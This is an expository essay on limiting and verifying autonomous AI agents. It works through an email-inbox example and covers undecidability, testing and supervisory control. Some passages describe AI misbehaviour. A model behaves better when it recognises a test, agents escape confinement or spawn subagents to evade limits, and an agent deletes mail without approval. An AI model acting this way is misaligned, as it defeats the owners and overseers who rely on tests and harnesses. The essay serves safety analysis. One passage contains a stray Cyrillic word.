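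The efficacy scale fits software agents badly. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the agent affects the world only through human intermediaries. An agent that deletes real email fits none of these categories, because it acts without an intermediary but doesn't handle physical objects.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an agent's profile can change greatly when a developer gives it tools, memory or a new environment. An agent with open-ended autonomy can make such changes itself.

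### Hard cases

A *command shell* is a tool that runs a line of text as a command to the computer. If the owner of the inbox agent adds one so that the agent can convert attachments, its list of tools grows only from five to six, but the agent can now write programs, install software and contact any server the computer can reach. It can do all this because the computer executes the text it is given. Email is also free text, but the person who receives it can ignore it. On a sealed machine with no network, no passwords and only copies of the attachments, the shell would accept any number of commands without affecting anything outside that machine.

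Some agents write their own tools. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, builds a library of skills that it has checked and combines them into larger ones. A new tool that only calls old ones doesn't let the agent do anything it couldn't already do step by step. If the inbox agent writes a tool called "tidy" that archives four hundred newsletters, the mail server still carries out four hundred archive actions. An owner who approves "tidy" by name may not realise this, so the tool makes supervision harder even though the agent's range is the same. If the new tool may contain arbitrary code, the agent effectively has shell access.

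An agent that starts other agents can get around limits set for each agent separately. Ten agents that may each delete fifty messages can together delete five hundred. Each new agent also starts with its own context, which contains the owner's conditions only if the first agent passed them on. In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels, the "user" can be another AI agent, so an agent may be at level 4 even though no person approves anything. If the new agents have no more access than the first agent, they cannot take any action that was impossible for it. They may be able to if the first agent can choose which tools and passwords they receive.

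Lasting memory lets an agent follow a plan from one run to the next, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it increases goal complexity. It also lets a sentence in a January email influence a deletion in March, which a test that starts with an empty memory will not reveal. Memory adds no actions, so an agent that can only archive mail remains bounded however much it remembers. But if it can also schedule its own runs and add to its own list of jobs, it can extend its tasks.

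A chess programmer cannot foresee her program's games. If she could, she would play as well as it does. But the program's autonomy is bounded, because each position allows only a limited number of legal moves and a move only changes the board. Whether anyone can predict a program's behaviour is therefore a separate question from what that behaviour can affect.

A finite interface becomes open-ended in effect when the agent can use it to gain access that nobody listed. The agent can do this by running code on a connected machine, obtaining passwords, or starting agents with wider access than its own. It may also need only a combination of ordinary tools. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read its owner's email and open web pages could take over many of the owner's accounts. An agent's autonomy is open-ended in another respect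 when it can set its own tasks, even if its tools stay the same.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line at code. Their scale starts with a program that merely prints a model's output and rises through models that choose between paths, call tools, and decide whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent, at the top, can create and execute new code. The case against building one runs roughly as follows:

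1. The more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risks to safety, privacy and security.
2. Below the top level, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block communication with third parties.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee, and might override human control.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms.
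5. Developers should therefore build only semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

Step 3 is right about a shell on a connected machine. The support for step 1 is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them by the values at stake. This method identifies what could go wrong but does not measure how fast the risk grows. Step 4 is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which they accept that agents become more helpful at each level of autonomy and that more autonomous ones may find environmental solutions people would miss.

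They also recall a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and only people comparing different warning systems discovered the mistake. This is a good reason to supervise any decision to launch missiles but a weak reason to forbid agents to write code, since a machine that could only choose whether to launch would need the same supervision.

The most persuasive reply is that a ban on one level of autonomy confuses how closely an agent is supervised with how far its actions can reach. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think that an agent without supervision may be justifiable in a closed environment, where its actions have no outside consequences. They add that a user's involvement may sometimes make the result worse, if the material is too complex for her to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and would accept full autonomy only if the agent's effects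 are wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited and reliably in line with what people want. On either view, an agent that writes and runs programs all night on an isolated machine may be safer than one with a short list of fixed tools and access to a company's bank account.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this. Their scale puts every agent that creates and executes new code at the top, but their text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that stays inside a sealed machine would not meet that definition. The remaining disagreement is about whether the agent can get out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping from such confinement. Where nobody can show that the agent will stay confined, the ban is a reasonable precaution.

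Autonomy is hardest to bound in research agents. Hughes and colleagues argue that a fixed body of data is unlikely to teach a system to make discoveries, because a discoverer has to keep adapting to what it has already found. The discoverer proposes a hypothesis, tests it against evidence, records the result and starts again. They conclude that any superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended. If this is right, nobody can list a research agent's results in advance, and an agent restricted to results that someone could list would be useless.

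It doesn't follow that the agent's means must be unlimited. FunSearch discovered new results in pure mathematics by generating and improving programs, which does not require access to unrelated systems such as email. Hughes and colleagues point out that such successes are confined to particular domains, and that self-play in a game cannot by itself produce science that combines distant fields or involves acting in many different settings. An agent doing that kind of work will probably need data, instruments and software that its operator did not anticipate. It could ask for each of them, and the delay seems justified when the new access extends outside the laboratory.

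Asking helps only if the person who answers understands the request. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and consider it an open problem to direct them effectively while keeping them open-ended. If a system's products become too complex for people to understand, people can no longer give it informed guidance. By the definition above, the system also stops being open-ended for them, because they no longer learn from it.

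## Whether an agent's behaviour can be known in advance

People can set a boundary on an agent without predicting what it will do. The owner of the inbox doesn't know which messages her agent will suggest deleting, and she wouldn't need the agent if she did. She does need to know that it will never delete a message without her approval.

### What an agent will, might and will never do

Knowing what an agent *will* do means knowing which action $a$ it will choose next, given a trace $h$. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same inbox can lead to different runs, and even a perfect forecast would consist of probabilities. Knowing what an agent *might* do means knowing every trace that could occur, and knowing that it will *never* do something means knowing that none of those traces contains it.

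An exact list of the agent's possible traces would answer every question of the form "will it ever do this?", but the owner can manage with a list that includes extra traces, as long as it leaves out no possible one. Suppose she wants to know whether the agent will ever delete anything. Its only tool reads messages, and she assumes the model might request anything. Most of the runs she lists will never happen, but none includes a delete action, so she can rule out deletion.

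No number of runs without a deletion can prove that the agent will never delete an unapproved message, though a single such deletion proves that it might. The owner must therefore either find an argument that covers every run or accept a probability.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It is impossible to write a program that reads the code of any agent and reports, always correctly and in finite time, whether that agent will ever delete a message without approval. Alan Turing discovered the reason in 1936.

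Turing's *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Suppose a program $D$ could do this for every program and input. Someone could then write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program and uses $D$ to determine whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If $D$ outputs "it stops", $G$ runs forever, and if $D$ outputs "it runs forever", $G$ stops. When $G$ is given its own code, $D$'s output is wrong either way, so $D$ cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no program can solve it for every case.

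The checker for agents fails because it would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program $T$ and input $I$.
2. Write an agent that first runs $T$ on $I$ in a simulation that touches no mail, and then deletes message 12 without asking.
3. This agent deletes the message if $T$ stops on $I$, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. A checker that was right about every agent would be right about this one, and so would reveal whether $T$ stops on $I$.
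5. No program can reveal that for every $T$ and $I$, so no such checker exists.

Deletion plays no special part in this argument. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published the general theorem. Let $\varphi_p$ be the function that program $p$ computes, and let $C$ be a set of programs such that

$$\varphi_p=\varphi_q \;\Rightarrow\; (p\in C \Leftrightarrow q\in C).$$

If a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples for agents: using only approved interfaces and staying within a refund limit. This limitation does not apply to whether the code contains the word "delete", which depends on how someone wrote the program and can be checked with a text search.

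Even a program that does not refer to itself can be hard to predict. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. The program passed all of its tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

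Pérez-Acle also proves that for rules of the form "never do X", someone who watches long enough will catch every violation, but no sound method can clear every program that complies. Adding rules does not solve this, because any sound rulebook of $n$ bits fails to clear some compliant program only about $n$ bits long. Duties are harder to check. For the rule "every customer eventually gets an answer", no general method can confirm either compliance or violation, since an answer that has not arrived may still come.

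### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their proof uses the construction above, with a routine that harms humans in place of the deletion. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will do harm.

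"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends its argument from all programs to a single superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then amount to checking every program, so the paper concludes that nobody can compute a containment strategy. It accepts that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero.

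Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas an engineer wants to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but that doesn't prevent anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check, and could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

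Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) works for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers. But they think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted that much. That may be true, but it is a judgement about which machines would be useful, and the theorem does not support it.

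CSER is right about the logic, but its advice is harder to follow because many developers want their agents to run arbitrary programs, as a coding agent with a command shell can. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, attribute the problem to this combination of a model and a general-purpose computer. In their construction, the model always finishes its own calculation. It requests a harmless program $p$ and, if $p$ returns a result, requests a dangerous program $q$. Whether the agent ever requests $q$ depends on whether $p$ stops, so the tool makes the agent's behaviour undecidable even though the model itself is finite. According to *The Two Boundaries* (2026), developers can instead make an agent's behaviour decidable by restricting the language in which it writes programs, but the agent can then express less.

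The definition of containment also has a weakness, because it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, containment is easy, since one can block everything. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect sorting of programs into harmful and harmless, which safety does not need. Pérez-Acle turns this into a positive result about gatekeepers. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and it can admit or refuse the programs in between. The inbox agent's harness must allow reading and approved deletions, but it may refuse a strange script merely because nobody can work out what the script does. A harness that blocks unapproved deletions as the model requests them doesn't have to predict them.

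### Whether an access right can leak

An agent that cannot open the payroll folder today may gain access tomorrow if another user or agent grants it the right. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked when it is possible to rule this out.

They represent a system's access rules as a table with a row for each *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each *object*, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out simple operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

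A right *leaks* when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. Many leaks are intentional, as Sam's gifts to Joe were, so anyone checking whether a right can leak should first remove from the table everyone the owner trusts not to pass it on.

No algorithm can answer the question for every table and every set of commands. Harrison and colleagues prove this by building a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the table. The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, so predicting that leak would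 solve the halting problem. The result is surprising because the commands themselves contain no loops or arithmetic.

Harrison and colleagues show that for at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table. This also limits CSER's reply, because concentrating on one particular system doesn't help unless someone has chosen that system so that it can be checked.

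Whether rights can leak is decidable for some restricted systems. If every command performs only one operation, no command can both create an object and grant rights to it. The shortest possible leak then has a limited length, and an algorithm can try every sequence of commands up to that limit. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how hard this restricted problem is. Ordinary systems don't meet the one-operation restriction, because creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. The question is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, but deciding it probably takes exponential time.

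In the same year, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed to settle the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. But in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, Sandhu (1992) judged that most security policies of practical interest fall among the undecidable cases of the 1976 model.

Harrison and colleagues thought that their theorem should not discourage anyone from verifying operating systems. They compared it to a result about ambiguous grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it allows a sentence with two readings, but a simple test shows that the grammars of most programming languages do not. A grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous, but nobody can be sure.

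Someone who deploys agents can take the same approach. The general question is hard because commands can create new subjects and give them rights, as when an agent starts other agents and chooses their passwords. If the inbox agent cannot start other agents, open accounts or share its access, and nobody else can extend its rights, then the table never changes and the agent's future rights are the ones it has now.

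### Finite systems and proved parts

All these theorems assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. If a program is limited to $T$ steps, a checker can run it for $T$ steps and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that there is no general shortcut, because any checker that is always right must take nearly $T$ steps on at least one program.

A checker for agents would also have to try every input. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible emails of 100 tokens each. Most are gibberish, but an exhaustive proof has to include them. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem for agents with finite limits is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The behaviour of a finite agent can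 therefore be checked in principle, but not in practice unless the system has some structure that a proof can use.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose to build in that structure from the beginning. Developers would start with components proved to have some property, and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way would have the property, whatever its size, so nobody would have to inspect the finished product. For example, one layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, so a stack of a hundred layers does too.

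For properties that are harder to build in, Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the model's outputs with a *judge function*, which checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filter works for any model that is certain to stop. The judge cannot check an output that never arrives, so they want every AI system to have a guaranteed end.

An agent loop can undo both guarantees. The loop may run forever even if each call to the model finishes, and the judge has examined only single outputs, whereas the rule may concern the whole run. A counter that ends every run after, say, 50 steps solves the first problem. Melo and colleagues argue that a guaranteed end makes it possible in principle for a computer to check whether a system is aligned, though it does not make the system aligned.

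Knowing that a program always halts is enough to decide its behaviour only if its inputs are also limited, as they are in the paper's example of a neural network. Suppose a program receives a number $n$, runs another program $T$ for $n$ steps, and deletes the owner's mail if $T$ has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it deletes the mail for some value of $n$ only if $T$ eventually stops, so deciding in general whether such a program could ever delete the mail would require solving the halting problem.

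Franco and Gershenson point out that agents proved safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read confidential mail but cannot send anything, and another can send mail but cannot read confidential mail. Neither can reveal a secret to an outsider alone, but together they can if the first is able to leave notes for the second. This doesn't refute the method of Melo and colleagues, which requires a proof for the way parts are combined as well as for the parts themselves. But it suggests that much of the work will be in proving combinations safe, since agents are useful to one another largely because they exchange text.

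### Proofs about neural networks

In an agent, the component whose behaviour most needs a proof is the language model, which is a neural network. *Neural network verification* tries to prove that for every input in a given region, a network's output stays within given limits. Take the spam filter with its decision boundary at $p(x)=1/2$. If the list of numbers $x$ represents one invoice, a verification tool might prove that

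$$p(x')<\tfrac12 \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i-x_i|\le 0.01 \text{ for all } i.$$

This proves that no small change to those numbers will ever make the filter classify the invoice as spam, even though infinitely many such changes are possible.

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of that year's competition, held in Lisbon, as an objective comparison of scalability and speed. In both years the tools received each network with a specification in a standard mathematical format.

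This work is hard to apply to the inbox example because it needs such a specification. The условие "the owner has not approved this deletion" does not describe a small region around an example, because she can give or withhold approval in countless ways, and her approval may be thousands of words away from the request that depends on it. The language models behind current agents are also much larger than the networks these tools usually handle.

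The gap remains for whole agents too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, on specifying, verifying and enforcing limits on agents. It concludes that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task. Ordinary software is easier to verify, and CSER mentions a proof that an operating system is correctly implemented. At present, someone might prove that a harness never carries out an unapproved deletion, but nobody can prove that a large language model will never request one.

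### What test runs can show

Where there is no proof, people run the agent many times and watch. They can't try everything. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of 20 steps can produce

$$5^{20}\approx 9.5\times10^{13}$$

sequences of tools. At a thousand runs a second, trying each sequence once would take about 3,000 years. If each tool can also act on any of 500 messages, the number rises to $2500^{20}$, or about $9\times10^{67}$.

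Sampling gets around this. Let $p$ be the probability that a run contains a violation. The probability that $n$ independent runs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. If this equals 0.05, then

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 runs without a violation, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.003, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true violation rate were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 runs would be less than 5%. The bound does not depend on the number of possible sequences. A thousand runs cover almost none of them, but a random sample contains common behaviour more often than rare behaviour, and the bound only concerns how often violations occur.

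If a company's agent sorts 10,000 inboxes every morning with a violation rate of 0.3%, about 30 owners a day could lose mail they wanted to keep. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. The same arithmetic applies to tests of how reliably a model follows an instruction.

The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and that they resemble the runs it is used to predict. A thousand runs on the same test inbox may reveal a lot about that inbox, but as evidence about other people's inboxes they are closer to a sample of one. The bound can also be badly wrong when conditions change. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of Yue's case, the 100 clean sessions before compaction would have bounded the rate of unapproved deletions at about 3%. That bound was correct for short contexts but did not apply to long ones, and after compaction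 the rate was 30%.

Tests can also miss rare triggers. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the agent misbehave, and each test run uses one randomly chosen email. The chance that the phrase appears in 1,000 runs is about 1%. If it appears in real mail only by accident, the harm will be rare too. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every email they send, and then the rate in the tests no longer predicts the rate in use. Pérez-Acle found a similar contrast in simulations with 2.2 million random programs and a set of programs designed to defeat the checker. The theoretical obstacle arose with the designed programs and was not typical of the random ones.

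Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Melo and colleagues note that a large enough model could in theory pursue the intended objective during training and switch to another after deployment. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that leading models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. Suppose a model recognises nine test runs in ten and never misbehaves in those. Only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the bound on its rate of misbehaviour in such situations is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, clean runs give no bound, however many there are.

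## When blocking actions is enough to keep an agent within a boundary

Blocking a model's requests as it makes them can enforce some boundaries but not others, and *supervisory control theory* provides an exact test for which ones. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham introduced the theory in the 1980s, and engineers have applied it to production lines, traffic signals and communication protocols.

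### Plants, events and supervisors

Control engineers call the system they want to control the *plant*. A plant produces *events* one at a time. A *supervisor* watches the events and can block some of the possible next ones, but it does not choose among the rest.

Felli, Yadav and Sardina (2016), in *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition*, give the example of an industrial machine that its user can switch on, operate and switch off. While it is on, it may break down, and the user can then repair or dismantle it. A breakdown is an *uncontrollable* event, because nobody can forbid it. The other events are *controllable*. (Researchers also ask whether prompts can control a language model, which is a different question.)

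For the inbox agent, the supervisor is the part of the harness that checks tool requests. The plant is everything else, including the model, the mail server, the owner and everyone who writes to her.

| Event | Who or what causes it | Can the supervisor block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete message 12 | the agent | yes |
| Create a forwarding rule | the agent | yes |
| Approve the deletion of message 12 | the owner | no |
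| A new message arrives | an outside sender | no |
| A rule forwards a message | the mail server | no |

$\Sigma_u$ is the set of uncontrollable events, and $L$ is the set of all traces the plant could produce if the supervisor blocked nothing. As before, $L$ may include extra traces but must not omit any that can happen. If the designer forgets that the mail server forwards messages by itself, the supervisor may work in the model but fail in practice.

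### The controllability condition

Let $K\subseteq L$ be the set of acceptable traces, and let $\mathrm{pr}(K)$ be the set of all beginnings of acceptable traces, including the empty trace and the complete ones. The boundary $K$ is *controllable* if

$$\mathrm{pr}(K)\,\Sigma_u\cap L\subseteq \mathrm{pr}(K).$$

Blocking actions is enough only if, whenever the plant can follow the beginning of an acceptable trace with an event that the supervisor cannot block, the result is also the beginning of an acceptable trace. Otherwise, a run could be acceptable so far and then leave the boundary through an event that the supervisor cannot block.

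The boundary "no deletion before approval" passes the test. The supervisor cannot block approvals, new messages or automatic forwards, but none of these deletes anything, so they cannot add an unapproved deletion to a trace that has none. More generally, a boundary passes whenever the supervisor can block every event that would break it.

The boundary "no mail leaves automatically" does not meet the condition for enforcement by blocking actions. Suppose the agent creates a forwarding rule and a message then arrives. No mail has left yet, so this trace is acceptable. But the mail server can now forward the message, and the harness cannot prevent it, because the server applies rules without going through the harness.

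The owner can still have a stricter boundary that works. To find it, one removes the traces from which uncontrollable events can lead outside:

1. The trace "rule, arrival" has to go, because the server can then forward the message.
2. The trace "rule" has to go too, because a message can arrive at any time and lead to the trace that step 1 removed.
3. Creating the rule is a controllable event, so the supervisor blocks it, and the removal stops there.

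The remaining traces are those in which the agent never creates a forwarding rule. A tool for deleting rules would not change this, since a message might arrive before the agent used it. If a rule already existed when the run began, even the empty trace would be removed, and no supervisor could keep the agent within the boundary unless someone deleted the rule before the run.

The same reasoning can make a boundary useless. Felli and colleagues point out that "the machine never breaks down" is not controllable, because the machine may break down whenever it is on. The largest controllable part of that boundary is never switching the machine on. By contrast, "nobody ever dismantles the machine" is controllable, because the user can always choose not to dismantle it.

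There is always a single largest controllable part, which engineers call the *supremal controllable sublanguage*. Suppose $K_1$ and $K_2$ are both controllable parts of $K$. Any beginning of a trace in their union also begins a trace in one of them, and an uncontrollable event cannot lead out of that one. The union is therefore controllable, and so is the union of all the controllable parts. Reniers and Cai (2024) rely on this standard fact in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*. Because of this fact, the owner never has to choose between two equally good supervisors, as long as the supervisor sees every event.

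### Actions that finish by themselves

It can be hard to tell whether an action is controllable, because a harness often controls only the start of it. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to an agent that releases software. The agent plans a change, has it tested and scanned, gets a person's approval and starts the rollout. The boundary is that no release may go live while releases are frozen because of an incident.

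A rollout takes time, and once it has started, the deployment system completes it without requesting approval. An incident can occur before it finishes. When Gu and Zhu treated completion as uncontrollable, they found that no safe supervisor allows any deployment. When they optimistically assumed that the supervisor could block completion, their method produced one that allowed deployments, but a real harness could not have blocked completion when that supervisor required it.

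The remedy was to change the plant by splitting the rollout into two phases. The new version first waits in a staging area and goes live only after a separate "publish" request, which the supervisor can refuse. The supervisor has to exclude only two of the new model's 32 reachable states, those in which a release has gone live during a freeze. This leaves the agent able to deploy.

The same problem arises in an inbox if one request can delete four hundred messages. Under the rule "delete nothing after I say stop", the supervisor can block the initial request but may not be able to block the deletions that follow. If it can't, it has to forbid the bulk tool altogether to enforce the rule. The supervisor can still block deletions after the owner objects if the tool deletes one message per request, or if it moves messages to the trash and needs a separate request to empty it.

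### What the supervisor has to observe

A supervisor can also fail because it doesn't see enough. Let $P(s)$ be what remains of a trace $s$ after one erases the events that the supervisor cannot observe. If $P(s)=P(s')$, the supervisor has to make the same decision after $s$ as after $s'$. Feng Lin and Wonham called a boundary *observable* if this never causes a conflict. For all $s,s'\in\mathrm{pr}(K)$ with $P(s)=P(s')$ and every controllable event $e$,

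$$se\in\mathrm{pr}(K)\ \text{ and }\ s'e\in L\ \Rightarrow\ s'e\in\mathrm{pr}(K).$$

So if $e$ is acceptable after one trace, it must also be acceptable after every other trace that looks the same to the supervisor and that $e$ can follow.

*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) states the classical theorem that combines the two conditions. For a non-empty $K$, there is a supervisor under which the plant produces exactly the traces in $\mathrm{pr}(K)$ if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable. Such a supervisor stops every violation and never blocks an acceptable step.

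Suppose the owner approves a deletion by selecting a message and pressing "approve", and the harness records the press but not the selection. Let $s$ be the trace in which she selects message 12 and presses the button, and $s'$ the trace in which she selects message 13 instead. The harness records the same events in both cases, but deleting message 12 is acceptable only after $s$, so "no deletion before approval" is controllable but not observable. The harness can either block both deletions, which makes her approval pointless, or risk letting the agent delete the wrong message.

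A better record of each approval fixes this. In Gu and Zhu's design, an approval includes a *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from the approved item, and the harness accepts the approval only for an item with the same fingerprint. If the owner approves a draft reply and the agent then rewrites it, the fingerprint changes and the harness no longer accepts the approval.

An approval also has to be used up. If the harness merely sets a flag that says "approved", the agent could send the same reply forty times. Gu and Zhu model the plant as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which events consume and produce tokens. The owner's approval produces a token and the action consumes it, so that

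$$\text{unspent approvals}=\text{approvals given}-\text{actions taken}\ \ge 0.$$

This guarantee holds whatever the model writes, because the agent cannot act without a token. It also holds for any number of approvals. A supervisor with a fixed number of states could not guarantee that, because it can count only up to a fixed limit.

With incomplete observation, there may no longer be a single best supervisor. Suppose the harness still cannot record which message the owner selects, but can decide beforehand which messages she can select. If it offers only message 12, any approval must be for message 12, so the harness can safely allow that deletion. The same reasoning applies if it offers only message 13. If it offers both, it cannot tell which deletion she approved. A supervisor that offers only message 12 and one that offers only message 13 each allow a deletion that the other does not,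 so someone has to choose between them.

### Safety properties

Computer security has a parallel theory about programs that watch other programs. It concerns *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at some definite moment, after which nothing can repair it. Formally, let $P$ now be the set of infinite traces that satisfy the rule, and let $x_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ events of $x$. The rule is a safety property if

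$$\forall x\notin P\ \ \exists n\ \ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y\notin P.$$

"No deletion before approval" is a safety property because an unapproved deletion violates it immediately. "The owner eventually gets her list of suggestions" is not a safety property, because the list may still arrive however long she has waited.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds on Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor able only to watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to act on what has happened so far, so if a rule can be broken without any finite trace showing it, there is never a moment at which the monitor should step in.

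A monitor may be unable to enforce a safety property when it cannot block some events. For example, "no mail leaves automatically" is a safety property because the first automatic forward breaks it, but the harness cannot block that forward. Schneider's condition covers whether a violation shows up in time, but not whether the supervisor can still prevent it, which is a matter of controllability.

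Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also hold back actions and insert them later. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor can enforce this rule, even though it is not a safety property, by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation and then releasing both.

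Ray proves that a gate for agents cannot enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation if it has to decide on each action before the next one. If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and the payment cannot be recalled. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was going to confirm. Letting the gate replace one action with another does not enable it to enforce any more rules.

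Delaying actions is also awkward in an agent loop, because the model usually waits for the result of one action before it chooses the next. A harness could hold a reply in the outbox until the agent has filed a copy, since the agent doesn't need the reply to arrive first. But it couldn't delay reading a message this way, because the agent would need the contents to choose its next action.

Ray shows that a gate can enforce a rule exactly if and only if the rule is a safety property and a program can always decide whether the run so far is still acceptable. A gate therefore cannot exactly enforce "run no script that would ever delete mail", because the halting problem means that no program can always decide whether a script would do so.

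### Finishing the task

A supervisor that refuses everything satisfies every safety property, so the theory also requires that the supervisor always leave some way to finish. Confusingly, engineers call such a supervisor *nonblocking*. According to *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025), the standard method guarantees that the supervisor is nonblocking, meets every requirement, restricts only controllable events and restricts them no more than necessary.

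A nonblocking supervisor always leaves the agent a way to finish, but the agent may not take it. Gu and Zhu prove that a run under such a supervisor finishes with probability one if the agent always has some chance of proposing each permitted action and the uncontrollable events also keep occurring. A script that picks actions at random meets the condition on proposals, but a language model might not, because it could repeat a refused request forever or give up.

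A requirement to finish a task becomes a safety property when it has a deadline, because it then fails at a definite moment. For example, "The owner gets her list within 50 steps" fails when step 50 ends without a list. Blocking actions still can't enforce this requirement, because blocking never produces a list, so the supervisor must be able to make something happen.

### Supervisors that can force events

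Reniers and Cai add a set $\Sigma_f$ of *forcible* events, which the supervisor can trigger to pre-empt any other event possible at that point. An event can be forcible without being controllable. For example, air traffic controllers can make a plane land within 15 minutes, but they cannot keep it from landing eventually.

With forcing, a boundary has to satisfy a weaker condition. After every $s\in\mathrm{pr}(K)$, one of two things must hold. Either no uncontrollable event can lead outside, as before, or

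$$\exists f\in\Sigma_f:\ sf\in\mathrm{pr}(K)\quad\text{and}\quad \forall\sigma\notin\Sigma_f:\ s\sigma\notin\mathrm{pr}(K).$$

The first half of the formula requires a forcible event that keeps the trace inside the boundary. The second half is needed because forcing pre-empts acceptable events as well as unacceptable ones, so a supervisor that achieves exactly $K$ can use forcing only where every next step in $K$ is forcible. Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor for $K$ exists if and only if $K$ satisfies this condition. As in the classical theory, there is a largest part of $K$ that satisfies it, and they provide an algorithm that finds this part.

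Forcing would help an owner whose agent has started a bulk deletion. The harness can kill the job when she says stop, so it does not have to forbid the bulk tool in advance. Yue killed the job by hand when she ran to her Mac mini. Forcing works only if the kill comes before the next deletion. OpenClaw's "steer" setting delivers a message only after running tools have finished, which is too late to pre-empt them, and even an immediate kill cannot recall a request that the mail server has already accepted. The harness could also try to force the removal of a forwarding rule as soon as the agent creates one. But a message might arrive in the same second and be forwarded, because the harness cannot delay incoming mail.

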